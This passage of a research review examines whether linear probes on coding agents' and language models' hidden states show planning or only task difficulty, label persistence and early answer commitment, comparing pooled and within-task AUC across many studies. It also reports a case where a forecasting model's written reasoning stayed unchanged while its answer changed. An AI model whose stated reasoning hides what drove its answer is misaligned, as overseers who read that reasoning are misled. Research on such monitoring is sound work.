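Symmetric flips also don't explain why the curve flattens. They should keep shrinking a probe's advantage towards zero, but on Pro it shrinks only from 0.15 to 0.10 between 25 and 50 steps. Lasting differences between tasks would explain this well. The formula would match both Pro values if about a quarter of the states came from runs whose label never changed, half of them passing and half failing, and the label in the other runs had a 2.4 per cent chance of flipping at each step. The advantage would then level off at about 0.08.

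That match isn't evidence by itself, because two adjustable numbers can fit any two reasonable points. One-way repair also produces a curve that drops steeply and then flattens, even if tasks don't differ. But there is independent evidence that tasks differ a great deal. In *Continue or Restart?* (2026), at least 71 per cent of the variation in coding agents' success comes from differences between tasks, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found large task effects in the runs from the coding-agent study.

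### A stable fact and a stable belief

So far, "persistence" has meant that the code's true status stays the same. The model's belief about the code can also persist, even when that belief is wrong. If an agent believes its broken patch works and doesn't change it, the label stays at "fail" while the belief stays at "pass".

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a probe that seems to follow the answer a model keeps rather than the truth. Tran asked language models short factual questions and trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden states whether each first answer was correct. Tran then applied the frozen probe again after the user's next message. Qwen2.5-7B kept 81 wrong answers when asked to answer again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 distinct questions involved, though it shouldn't have risen if the probe tracked truth. The score also rose when the user supplied the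 correct answer and the model adopted it, and it fell when the user talked the model out of a correct answer.

The result is more a warning than a general law. It held up for Qwen2.5-7B on questions outside the probe's training data. There was some support for it in Llama-3-8B after Tran cleaned up the model's answers, but it did not hold up in four other models. Tran also didn't alter the hidden states, so the evidence is correlational.

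A coding agent's beliefs could break the formula's independence assumption. The agent will presumably keep editing code it doubts and stop editing code it is confident in. Among programs that fail now, the ones it doubts would then be more likely to pass later, but a probe that reads the agent's belief gives them lower scores. This would push the probe's AUC on later outcomes below the formula's value. Further edits might also break programs that pass now but that the agent doubts, which would raise the AUC. These two effects could cancel out, so the AUC could match the formula even if the independence assumption is false.

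### Does a belief about the present already contain the forecast?

A more basic objection to separating present estimates from forecasts is that a good enough belief about the present already determines what to expect. So for an ideal predictor, the two might be the same.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) make this idea precise in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They consider text from a process that moves between phases a reader can't observe directly. A reader's "belief state" is the probability they give to each phase, which they update with every new token. One example is an endless string that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading midway and sees "01" knows that the random digit comes next. Someone who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 was the fixed one or the random one. Both should give the next digit a 50 per cent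 chance of being 1. But the first reader knows that the digit after that will be 0, while the second should give it a 75 per cent chance of being 1. Both readers can make these forecasts without planning, using only their beliefs about the string's current phase.

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings from processes like this one. They recovered the belief states from the residual stream with linear regression. In one process, many different beliefs imply the same next token, so a network could predict it while ignoring the differences between them. But the distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between ideal beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) and poorly matched differences in next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). The network kept information that would become useful only later. The experiments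 used processes with three to five phases and two or three possible tokens, whereas a language model could hold the belief state of natural language only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues also did not test whether the networks update their beliefs in the ideal way.

The objection makes horizon probes even harder to interpret. Suppose a model gives probability *q*ᵢ to being in situation *i* now, and code in that situation has a chance *f*ᵢ(*k*) of passing *k* steps later. The best forecast is then the sum of *q*ᵢ × *f*ᵢ(*k*) over all situations, a weighted sum of present beliefs that a linear probe can compute. The model needs to supply only the *q*ᵢ, because researchers fit the probe's weights to the later outcomes, and those weights can hold the *f*ᵢ(*k*). With a new probe for each horizon, the same present beliefs can yield forecasts for 5, 25 and 50 steps, even if the model never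 computed them.

The objection does rule out a sharp line between "about the present" and "about the future", since a plan would help to predict what the agent will write and so would itself be part of an ideal belief state. But a hidden state that predicts the outcome only through the present pass-or-fail label still differs from one that also contains, for example, how nearly finished the patch is, how hard the task is, or which file the agent will edit next. Only the last of these could be lookahead, and only if the model also used it to choose its present action.

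### What the hidden state adds

The useful quantity is therefore how much information the hidden state adds about the future label once we know the present label. This is the conditional mutual information *I*(*h*ₜ ; *y*ₜ₊ₖ | *y*ₜ), where *h* is the hidden state and *y* the label. It is zero if the hidden state predicts the future label only through the present one.

*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to estimate such quantities with ordinary probes. Applied here, it would mean training one probe on the present label alone, with zeros in place of the hidden state, and a second on the label and the hidden state together. The difference between their average losses on new data is the estimate:

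*added information = loss(label) − loss(label and hidden state)*

The loss is log loss, measured in bits, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Suppose 20 per cent of failing programs pass 25 steps later. A probe given only the fact that a program is failing can do no better than assign each one a 20 per cent chance of passing, and its average loss is 0.72 bits. If the hidden state lets the second probe divide the failing programs into two equal groups, with chances of 10 and 30 per cent, the loss falls to 0.675 bits, so the hidden state has added about 0.05 bits of information.

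Giving both probes the present label, and only one of them the hidden state, tests whether the hidden state adds information about the future. Training one probe on the hidden state and another on the label, then subtracting their scores, tests only which predicts better. *Conditional probing* calls this second method "baselined probing". On Pro, it would compare the probe's 0.65 with a possible persistence baseline of 0.73, which could suggest that the hidden state adds nothing. But a hidden state can be a poor guide to the present label and still contain information about the future that the label lacks.

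A positive result would still not establish lookahead, because the hidden state could also improve predictions by encoding partial progress and task difficulty, which the present label doesn't capture. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by giving both probes the number of tests that currently fail and the agent's usual success rate on the task, in addition to the label. The difference in the probes' performance would then exclude most of what the hidden state could add by encoding progress and difficulty.

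## Is the probe only recognising hard tasks?

An agent's usual success rate on a task is a good predictor of whether its next attempt will succeed, even without any information from that attempt. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models, scoring each run by how often the same model had failed the same task in its other runs. This "difficulty oracle" reached an AUC of 0.945, while published monitors that follow an agent as it works often report between 0.85 and 0.94. A probe on hidden states has access to the task description, so its score could come from a rougher estimate of the same failure rate.

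### How a pooled AUC splits

AUC compares pairs, each with one failed and one successful run. When researchers pool runs from many tasks, the two runs in a pair may come from the same task or from different ones. The pooled AUC is therefore a weighted average:

*pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUC*

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task. In the earlier example of two Django bugs, 18 of the 100 pairs come from the same bug, so *w* is 0.18. The predictor based only on each bug's failure rate ties on those pairs and ranks 81 of the other 82 correctly, so its pooled AUC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988, or 0.90.

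*w* shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. If a benchmark had 500 tasks and the agent succeeded equally often on each, *w* would be 1/500, or 0.2 per cent. The real share is lower, because a task that the agent always solves or always fails contributes no same-task pairs. For Laguna's runs on SWE-bench Verified, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put it at 0.07 per cent. Across their main datasets, some of which mix several models, more than 99.93 per cent of pairs combined runs of different tasks, different models or both. If a monitor of Laguna went from guessing on same-task pairs to ranking them all correctly, and did not change on other pairs, its pooled AUC would rise by 0.0003.

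This doesn't prove that high pooled scores come from difficulty, because a monitor that recognised failing runs would also rank the cross-task pairs correctly and have an equally high pooled AUC. To distinguish it from a monitor that only recognises hard tasks, researchers have to compute the within-task AUC separately. That requires repeated attempts at the same task by the same model, with at least one success and one failure.

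### Monitors that follow the run

For the Llama runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained a predictor on what an observer could see in the first few turns, such as message lengths, error words, repeated actions and the text itself. (A turn is one message from the agent, so it roughly corresponds to a step.)

| Turns observed | Pooled AUC | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
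| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None (difficulty oracle) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On 67,074 runs by a much stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, the within-task AUC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 up to turn 20, although the pooled AUC was about 0.67. On the same runs, EarlyEval, a released system for predicting outcomes early, reached a pooled AUC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUC at that point was necessarily exactly 0.5, because nothing yet distinguished one attempt at a task from another. Five steps later it was still between 0.45 and 0.52. Overall, early monitors reached a within-task AUC of about 0.50 to 0.55.

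The difficulty oracle is an unfair comparison in one respect, because it uses the outcomes of other attempts at the same task. A simple predictor given only the bug report's text and the project's name reached a pooled AUC of 0.598 on the Llama runs and 0.616 on the Qwen3-Coder runs. Better features help a lot. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that reached 0.841 on unseen Verified tasks before any run began, and 0.786 from the problem statement alone. The best probe for the present correctness of Qwen's code scored 0.828 on Verified. The targets differ, since the predictor forecasts the agent's final success and the probe estimates whether the current code is correct, but a predictor can evidently get close to the probe's score by reading only the bug report.

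### Hidden states of the same coding agents

The most relevant test uses the coding agents themselves. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues took the Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had released and replayed the exact tokens the models had processed through Laguna and Qwen. They cut each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 turns and recorded the hidden state at the last token the agent had written, at layers 10, 20, 30 and 40. They trained a linear probe to predict from this state whether the run would succeed. As in the original study, no task appeared in both the training and test data.

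The within-task AUC averaged 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Only one combination of turn and layer, in Qwen, was significantly above chance after correction for multiple tests, with an AUC of 0.551. Laguna's pooled AUC exceeded its within-task AUC by 0.107 (90 per cent interval 0.046 to 0.165).

A broken procedure could produce a null result like this, so the probe was also tested with a feature that encoded the outcome, and it scored 1.0. With noise or shuffled labels, it scored about 0.5. The Laguna data covered 142 tasks with both outcomes, enough to detect a within-task AUC of about 0.554 or more. A weaker signal, such as 0.53, could have been missed.

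Probes could also use the hidden states to identify which project a task came from, with an AUC of up to 1.00, and to recover the length of the run almost perfectly (*R*² up to 0.98). On Laguna's runs, a baseline that used only measures of length (the token position, its logarithm and the number of turns) beat the best probe's pooled AUC at every checkpoint, by 0.03 to 0.09. Within a task, the same baseline scored 0.502 to 0.503, about chance. Presumably some bugs produce longer files and test outputs than others, and those bugs are harder.

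These early checkpoints are useful because many agents have probably not edited the code by turn ten, and label persistence can't help a probe before the first edit. A probe that predicts the outcome before then must be detecting the task's difficulty, or a plan or self-judgement that differs between attempts. The within-task results suggest that any signal that differs between attempts is weak.

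### What a same-task comparison cannot settle

This weakens the lookahead reading, but it does not replicate the horizon experiment, because these probes predicted whether the run would finally succeed, while those of Silva and colleagues predicted the status of the code up to 50 steps later. At step 30, a model could represent exactly what its next edit will do, even though its hidden state at step 5 contained no information about whether the run would succeed.

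The samples differ too. The replay stopped at turn ten, while the horizon curves include states up to step 50. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also excluded Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens to save memory. The median run in the full dataset is about 36,000 tokens long, so their Laguna sample probably over-represents short runs, whereas the horizon curves use only long ones.

A more basic problem is that comparing attempts at the same task removes the effect of any plan they share, along with the effect of difficulty. Suppose an agent always forms the same bad plan after reading a particular bug report. Most attempts will fail, so the task will look hard for this agent, and comparing the attempts can't show that the plan was the reason. A within-task AUC near 0.5 is therefore evidence against a strong signal from plans that vary between attempts, but it is little evidence about plans that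 all the attempts share.

Researchers could split the horizon experiment's AUC further, because two hidden states with different labels can come from the same run, one before a flip and one after it. Task difficulty can't help a probe rank such a pair. If the probes' advantage at 25 steps came only from pairs of states from different tasks, difficulty would be the natural explanation. If the advantage remained when comparing states from different runs of the same task at the same step number, that would rule out difficulty but not persistence. The step numbers need to match because a probe could otherwise rank many pairs by detecting how far each run had progressed.

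Until someone does this, the size of the horizon scores is only weak evidence about whether the probe is just recognising hard tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, Laguna's probe levelled off at about 0.60, roughly what the simple predictor got from bug reports and project names on other datasets, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

### A clue in layer 1

A more specific sign that some probes recognise the kind of task is the early success of the well-formedness probe on Pro. These are Laguna's AUCs at layer 1 and at the best layer, from Silva and colleagues:

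| Property | Verified, layer 1 | Verified, best | Pro, layer 1 | Pro, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.502 | 0.571 | 0.760 | 0.779 |
| Regression | 0.548 | 0.678 | 0.682 | 0.745 |
| Full correctness | 0.591 | 0.727 | 0.587 | 0.732 |

On Pro, the layer-1 probe for well-formedness already achieves more than 90% of the best layer's advantage over chance, but on Verified it does no better than chance. Qwen has a similar gap, scoring 0.727 at layer 1 on Pro and 0.499 on Verified.

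Silva and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to label balance, since more than 92 per cent of the Verified examples are well-formed, against 52 to 57 per cent on Pro. But balance doesn't explain why the first layer is enough for the probe. The probe may be recognising the project or its programming language, though they did not test this. Only Pro has several languages. If the code in some Pro projects nearly always fails the check, whatever the agent edits, the probe could predict the label for those projects just by identifying the project. The 52 to 57 per cent figure makes this more plausible, because it would be very strange for these models to leave code unparseable almost half the time.

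Keeping all runs of a task together doesn't prevent this, since two tasks from the same project can land on opposite sides of the split. The failure to transfer between benchmarks is also consistent with this. Layer-1 probes trained on Pro and tested on Verified scored 0.484 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. Holding out whole projects for testing would check the inference directly.

For full correctness, by contrast, layer-1 scores are nearly equal on the two benchmarks, later layers score much higher, and most of the signal transfers. The clue is therefore a reason to doubt the well-formedness probes and perhaps partly the regression probes, but much less the correctness probes behind the main horizon claim. The correctness probes could still be detecting difficulty, but from something subtler than the programming language.

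### Forecasts from the prompt alone

Silva and colleagues cite, among other precedents, probes that predict success before the model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B, a small model, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe on that state predicted whether the model's first attempt would pass the problem's tests with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. When Di Cicco subtracted the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden state, the probe still reached 0.842.

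So the probe wasn't just detecting long prompts. But the problems range from easy to hard, the model solved 40 per cent of them, and Di Cicco controlled only for prompt length. The benchmark's own difficulty ratings would have been a tougher baseline.

At the last token of the prompt, every attempt at a problem has the same hidden state, because the model has read the same text and hasn't yet generated anything. The probe must therefore give every attempt the same score, so its within-task AUC is 0.5 whatever the hidden state contains, and no control can change that. A forecast made at this point can only describe how this model tends to do on this task. It can't distinguish the attempts that will succeed from those that will fail, even if the model has already formed a plan.

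The hidden state can still contain more than the wording of the question. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) studied six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its probe is the direction from a model's average hidden state on trivia questions it gets wrong to the average on those it gets right. The main comparison was with a classifier trained on the same outcomes, which used a numerical summary of the question from a separate OpenAI text model instead of the hidden state.

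On new questions from the same trivia collection, the rival method did slightly better. On other kinds of questions, the probe's AUC was higher than the best baseline's by 0.05 to 0.18 for naming a city's country, 0.10 to 0.22 for birth years and 0.28 to 0.39 for simple sums. Neither method could predict success on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden state contains a signal of the model's own competence that the question's text lacks. In models that sometimes answer "I don't know", the probe's score also correlated with that answer, which is consistent with a signal of confidence.

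The failure on GSM8K matters for coding agents because their tasks also take multiple steps. A trivia question is hard mostly because the model lacks a fact, and the model may detect that as it reads the question. Success on a multi-step problem also depends on the steps, which a probe trained on trivia could not learn about.

### Hard for every model, or for this one?

If a model's hidden state contains information about its own competence, a probe should provide information that other models' results don't. Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Knowing Without Naming*. They asked six Qwen and Llama models to name the word that fits a definition, using 2,406 items in English and Chinese. For four of the models, they trained probes to predict failures from the model's hidden state before it answered. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.72.

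Xia and colleagues then predicted a model's failure on each item from the average failure rate of the other five models. These predictions scored 0.86 to 0.93. In Chinese, predictions from four simple features of the item, including the word's frequency and length, scored 0.73 to 0.75, while no probe scored above 0.67. Xia and colleagues conclude that most of what their probes detect is difficulty that the models share. They still consider the probe useful as a warning signal, because it needs only one pass through one model.

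Their conclusion is slightly stronger than the scores support. As with the persistence baseline, the test is whether the hidden state improves a forecast that already includes the other models' failure rates. But anyone who claims that the probe detects more than task difficulty now has to show it. The same may be true of coding agents. Across the 500 Verified tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.863 between Laguna's and Qwen's success rates, even though different companies built the two models.

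The answer may also depend on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes with four baselines built from the prompt, the most generous of which included a label for each question's expected difficulty. For Qwen3-1.7B, on 784 factual questions, the hidden state improved accuracy in predicting whether the model would answer correctly by only 2.4 percentage points over the strongest baseline, a difference within the noise.

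On two other sets of questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the baselines by 21 to 25 points, two to six times Qwen's margin on the same sets. Most of its advantage remained when Kazei applied a probe trained on one set to another. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the margin was almost the same for a larger Qwen model. Kazei points out that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it would confidently get wrong, and the published accounts of Qwen's training describe nothing similar. This stage may have strengthened a signal of the model's own knowledge. However, the baselines didn't include other models' failure rates, so some of Llama's margin could still come from recognising questions that are hard for models in general.

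### Evidence that single runs are predictable

Some results for run-level prediction look much better. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict failure from the first round of interaction and used them to stop agents early. They studied three small models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in TextCraft, a game about crafting items from recipes, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. A run had to pass a check at each of its first six rounds, and they set the thresholds so that about 90 per cent of the runs that would have succeeded passed every check. In the best case for each environment, stopping early saved 60.2 per cent of the generated tokens in TextCraft and 54.9 per cent in WebShop.

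Ruan and colleagues compared the probes with a monitor that used only the agent's behaviour, such as the length of its outputs and any error messages. In the first round, this monitor was barely better than chance, while the probes already did as well as the monitor did in any later round. This shows that the hidden states contain information that these behavioural features lack, but that information could be the task's difficulty, because the hidden states contain the task description and the behavioural features don't. A predictor that used only the task description would have been a better control. The dataset has four or eight runs of every task, so the within-task AUC would also be easy to compute.

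In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) compared only runs of the same task, so difficulty can't explain their results. They collected 50 runs per task from three models on three benchmarks, covering customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and dropped tasks on which every run had the same outcome. A separate text model turned each action and response into a vector. Their system, Precog-RM, learned across many tasks to place successful and failed runs of the same task far apart. For a new task, it compared a run with a few labelled examples. On complete runs of unseen tasks, its AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95.

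Successful and failed attempts at the same task can therefore be told apart quite well. But unlike the horizon probes, this system uses the agent's actions and the responses to them, not hidden states. It also scores complete runs, which contain most of what determined their outcomes, so the scoring is closer to grading than to forecasting. In the customer-service tasks, for example, success depends largely on the final state of a database, and the run includes the commands that changed it.

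The results were more modest for unfinished runs. Gill and colleagues let the system stop a run once it predicted the outcome with at least 90 per cent confidence. On customer service, it stopped 45 per cent of runs early and correctly predicted the outcome of 84 per cent of those, which saved 20 per cent of the steps. On function calling, it stopped 37 per cent early, predicted 90 per cent of those correctly and saved 16 per cent of the steps. Its early predictions for medical diagnosis were near chance.

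The timing of the signal may help explain the conflict. In the Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same set of runs at each point, so the rise can't come from short runs dropping out. They also discuss a monitor that does work on Verified, which raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and learns partly from intermediate test results, which describe the present state of the code. If the probe detects persistence, we would expect a within-task signal to appear only once there is some work to assess, but self-judgement would produce the same pattern.

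Within-task AUC also fell as the agent's capability rose. Across 17 models the correlation was −0.66, with AUC falling from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. All of these predictors used visible behaviour, so the result doesn't show that strong models' hidden states are uninformative. Weak agents may fail in more obvious ways, such as by repeating a command that doesn't work. If so, this would also help explain why Ruan and colleagues had more success with models of at most 7 billion parameters.

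### Choosing tasks and stopping runs

Difficulty signals are useful to anyone who has more tasks than computing time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this with the recorded coding runs. Each time a policy selected a task, the simulation drew one of that task's recorded runs at random, subtracted the run's tokens from a fixed budget and counted its outcome. With a budget of two million tokens, taking the tasks in rotation solved 53 of them with Qwen. Starting with the tasks on which another model had the highest success rate relative to the tokens needed solved about 167, close to the 173 solved by using Qwen's own success rates. The simulation took each task's average token use from the full set of records, which a real user wouldn't have, so the gain in practice would be somewhat smaller.

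Stopping bad runs helped much less than choosing tasks well. On 250 Laguna tasks, a policy that only stopped runs, using a monitor after five turns, did no better than rotation and solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the task-choosing policy. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy lowered the total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

They simulated monitors of varying quality to find out how good one would have to be for stopping runs to help. The threshold was a within-task AUC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. On the Qwen3-Coder runs, even a perfect monitor brought no benefit at budgets from two to ten million tokens. This is likely because a policy that picks easy tasks first starts few runs that will fail, so stopping those runs saves few tokens.

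The large token savings that Ruan and colleagues report are compatible with this, because they counted tokens saved while keeping about 90 per cent of the successes, and tokens saved by giving up on hard tasks count in full. If their probes rely on difficulty, the lost successes would be concentrated on tasks that the agent rarely solves, which may be the ones a user values most.

Stopping runs early is better suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting the same tasks many times. Gill and colleagues used their system to end attempts early while training Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks, and recorded the predicted outcome in place of the real one. One version cut the training computation by 47.3 per cent. The trained model then solved 31.9 per cent of the test tasks, compared with 35.0 per cent after normal training and 20.8 per cent before any. That version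 started with a larger model's labelled runs of every training task, and someone who gives an agent a new bug to fix has no such runs for comparison.

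## Has the model already settled on its answer when the probe reads it?

A language model may choose its answer before it writes out its reasoning. If it settles on an answer while reading the question, a probe on its hidden state at that point can predict the answer it will give hundreds of words later. This is again persistence, but of the model's own choice rather than a program's status. Several research groups have predicted a model's final answer, the answer's correctness or the response's length before the model finished writing, and some call the result planning.

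### Six properties of an unwritten response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim, concluding that models "plan at least part of their entire response in advance". They recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, let the model write its response, and trained probes to predict six properties of the response from the recorded state.

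| The model's task | What the probe predicts |
|---|---|
| Answer a general question | Number of tokens in the response |
| Solve a maths problem | Number of reasoning steps |
| Continue a story with a new animal | Which of four animals appears |
| Explain, then choose an option | Which of five options the model chooses |
| Analyse a hard exam question, then choose an option | Whether the choice is right |
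| Discuss a claim, then agree or disagree | Whether the verdict matches the facts |

The main experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes' predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models, and less strongly in the base models. For the other four properties, the probes beat random guessing in both kinds of model. They also did so when trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task. Within each model family, the probes predicted length and the animal better in larger models.

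Dong and colleagues say that a model exhibits "response planning" if a probe can predict a property of its response from the prompt's hidden state with more than trivial accuracy. This definition doesn't require the model to have considered any later part of the response, or to use the information the probe reads when it writes. It therefore includes cases that few people would call planning, such as when a probe predicts that the model will get a medical question wrong.

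Random guessing is also a weak baseline. The model always picked the most probable next token, so the prompt alone determined the whole response. Anyone who reads the prompts can predict that a request for an essay will get a longer response than a request for a capital city. To show that the model has worked out something about its response, the probe should beat a separate text model that reads the same prompt. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues made this comparison for trivia questions.

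Two further experiments come a little closer to isolating the model's own contribution. In the first, the researchers asked models to estimate the length of their responses. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths and the chat models' estimates were only slightly better, while the probes did much better than either. The hidden states evidently contain information that the models don't report, but it could still be about the prompt.

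The second experiment tested the probes for the animal and for the correctness of the exam answer at different points in the response. The probes did well at the start, worse in the middle and better again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, then attends to local wording, and finally has enough text to make the outcome clear. However, they applied their existing probes at the new positions instead of training new ones, so the dip may only mean that the hidden state stores the same information differently in the middle of a response. They also leave open whether any of this information influences what the model writes.

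### Length at the first token and at the last

Response length is a useful test case because a probe can detect either a forecast of it or a count, depending on when the probe reads the model. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *LARFT*. LARFT is a training method for models that write too much or too little. It rewards a model for matching a requested word count and also trains it to count the words in its own earlier outputs.

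After training Qwen2.5-7B, Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to predict the final length of the output from the hidden state at the first and last generated tokens. At the first token, probes on the early layers were almost useless, and the correlation rose sharply around layer 10. At the last token, the correlation was already high at layer 2. They call the model's ability at the first token "planning" and its ability at the last token "awareness". This difference suggests that the probes detect two different things, since counting existing text appears to need very little processing and estimating the length of future text needs more.

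A probe in the middle of a response could estimate the total length by adding the number of tokens so far to a rough guess about the rest. A probe reading at the first token can't use that count. But every training prompt asked for a particular length, between 10 and 4,000 words, and if the test prompts did too, the probe could succeed by recovering the requested length. LARFT would then improve the probe's score just by bringing the real lengths closer to the requested ones. A harder test would fix the requested length and check whether the probe can predict which responses will exceed it.

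### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Predicting which answer a model will give is a more direct test of early commitment. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes to predict a model's answer from its hidden state at the last token before its written reasoning, or "chain of thought". They conclude that models trained to follow instructions often determine their answer before they write any reasoning.

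Experiments with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model fine-tuned to answer forecasting questions, also suggest that the model settles on its answer early. The researchers used forced answering, which makes a model answer at once instead of finishing its reasoning. With a single pass through the model before any reasoning, they recovered both the answer it would later commit to and its confidence in that answer. They also measured how widely the model's early answers to each question were spread and used this to decide how to process the question. This cut the number of generated tokens by 30 to 47 per cent with no loss of accuracy, so a good deal of the reasoning was not improving the forecasts.

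They also changed the evidence in the prompt. Removing an influential source often changed the forecast but left the written reasoning unchanged. In those cases, the removal must have affected the forecast through something other than the written reasoning. Probes on the hidden states predicted the direction of the forecast's change 84 per cent of the time.

### How far an early answer can predict

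Suppose a model is answering a yes-or-no question. A probe reads which answer the model favours before the reasoning, and is right with probability *q*. The reasoning leaves that answer unchanged with probability *r*. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the model's changes of mind, the probe's reading matches the final answer with probability:

*accuracy = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)*

The second term covers the cases where the probe misreads the early answer and the model then switches to the one the probe predicted. With *q* at 0.95 and *r* at 0.9, the accuracy is 0.86. The formula doesn't include the number of reasoning steps, so if the answer rarely changes, predicting it two thousand tokens ahead is no more impressive than predicting it twenty tokens ahead.

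If a model settles on "yes" early and then selects arguments that support it, this counts as lookahead, because the model is using a representation of its later output to choose its present words. But a model could also form an opinion as it reads the question, write its reasoning without using that opinion, and reach the same answer because the same evidence is still in its context. A probe gives the same result in both cases. Even a model that selects arguments to fit its answer might represent only that answer, and not the steps that lead to it.

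A coding agent receives new information during a run, such as test output, that can overturn its early estimate. A forecasting model has all its evidence in the prompt, so there is much less that could change its estimate later.

### Predicting correctness, and a cut that came too late

Three groups claimed in 2025 that a model's hidden states can be used to predict whether its answer is right, as well as which answer it favours. According to the summary in Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), Afzal and colleagues predicted whether a chain of thought would succeed from the hidden state before it started, and David did so after its first few tokens. Anqi Zhang and colleagues predicted whether an intermediate answer was correct, so that the model could stop reasoning early.

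Kirin's study is one of the most careful on this question, partly because later versions corrected earlier ones. Its main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and sends each token through the same 48 layers four times. One of the tasks, Horizon Logic, gives the model some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

In the July 2026 version, Kirin described a "strict pre-answer" probe. Software cut off each response before the answer region, and the probe read only what remained. On the GSM8K maths problems, response length and token confidence (the probability the model assigned to the tokens it wrote) gave an AUC of 0.731, and adding the hidden states raised it to 0.797. On Horizon Logic, adding the hidden states raised the AUC by 0.141, with a wide 95 per cent interval from 0.004 to 0.290. Kirin presented this as prediction before the answer exists.

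A later audit found that 56 per cent of the answers stated the correct conclusion before the cut. For example, a model can write that the statement must be true, continue for a sentence, and then give its formal answer line. In such responses, the probe was scoring a conclusion the model had already written. In the November 2026 version, Kirin keeps the test but no longer describes it as strictly pre-answer.

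Kirin also checked the original scoring method on 600 other GSM8K problems and found that it wrongly marked 747 of 2,400 answers as incorrect. The combined probe was supposed to add hidden states to a baseline of surface features, but it in effect discarded the baseline. It compressed the handful of surface features together with 24,576 numbers from the hidden states, and the surface features kept about 0.01 per cent of the weight.

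For the November version, Kirin ran a new test with a fixed cut, chosen without looking at which answers were right. The cut was set at 48 tokens, the longest opening at which at least 75 per cent of the training responses had not yet stated an answer. A detector removed the responses that had already answered by then. Among the remaining 412 test responses, 45 of them wrong, the probe predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.758. Token confidence reached 0.515, barely above chance.

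### How much of this is the question?

The figure of 0.758 covers easy and hard questions together, and difficulty alone predicts a lot, as it does for coding agents. Using only the length of the proof a question needs and the length of its prompt gave 0.686. Kirin therefore repeated the experiment on 1,164 new questions, all from the two deepest levels of proof, and fixed the analysis before generating any data. The new baseline included six features of the question.

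| What the predictor uses | AUC on the new questions |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them | 0.734 |

The hidden states still seem to add useful information beyond token confidence alone. They add 0.053 over the fuller baseline, but the interval runs from −0.006 to 0.109, so the result is unresolved under Kirin's plan. That result also depended on how the software broke ties when dividing the questions into groups. Kirin tried 31 random ways of breaking them, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

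The baseline has a slight advantage because one of its six features is the correct option, which nobody would know for a new question. Kirin included it because the hidden states at 48 tokens contain the same information. Without this feature, a probe could gain an advantage over the baseline by detecting, for example, that the right answer is "unknown" and that the model does badly on such questions.

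### Two responses to the same question

Comparing a correct and an incorrect response to the same question holds difficulty constant. The test data for the new questions included 73 such pairs, and the probe scored the correct response higher in 74 per cent of them, compared with 52 per cent for the baseline. This is a much stronger signal than that of the early probes in coding agents, which had an AUC of about 0.51 within tasks.

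Kirin then looked at when each response stated its answer. Each response was scored by a probe that had not trained on that question, which gave 237 pairs. In 78 per cent of them, the wrong response stated its answer first. The probe ranked 76 per cent of those pairs correctly, but only 52 per cent of the other 52 pairs, which is about chance. The probe apparently detects that a response is about to answer early, and early answers on this task tend to be wrong. Kirin calls this consistent with the model hurrying towards a wrong answer.

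A simple classifier that counts words and short strings of letters predicted when an answer would arrive as well as the probe did. From the same 48 tokens, it ranked 75 per cent of the 73 test pairs correctly. The opening of a hurried response presumably already looks hurried, so either predictor could succeed without the model representing when it will answer.

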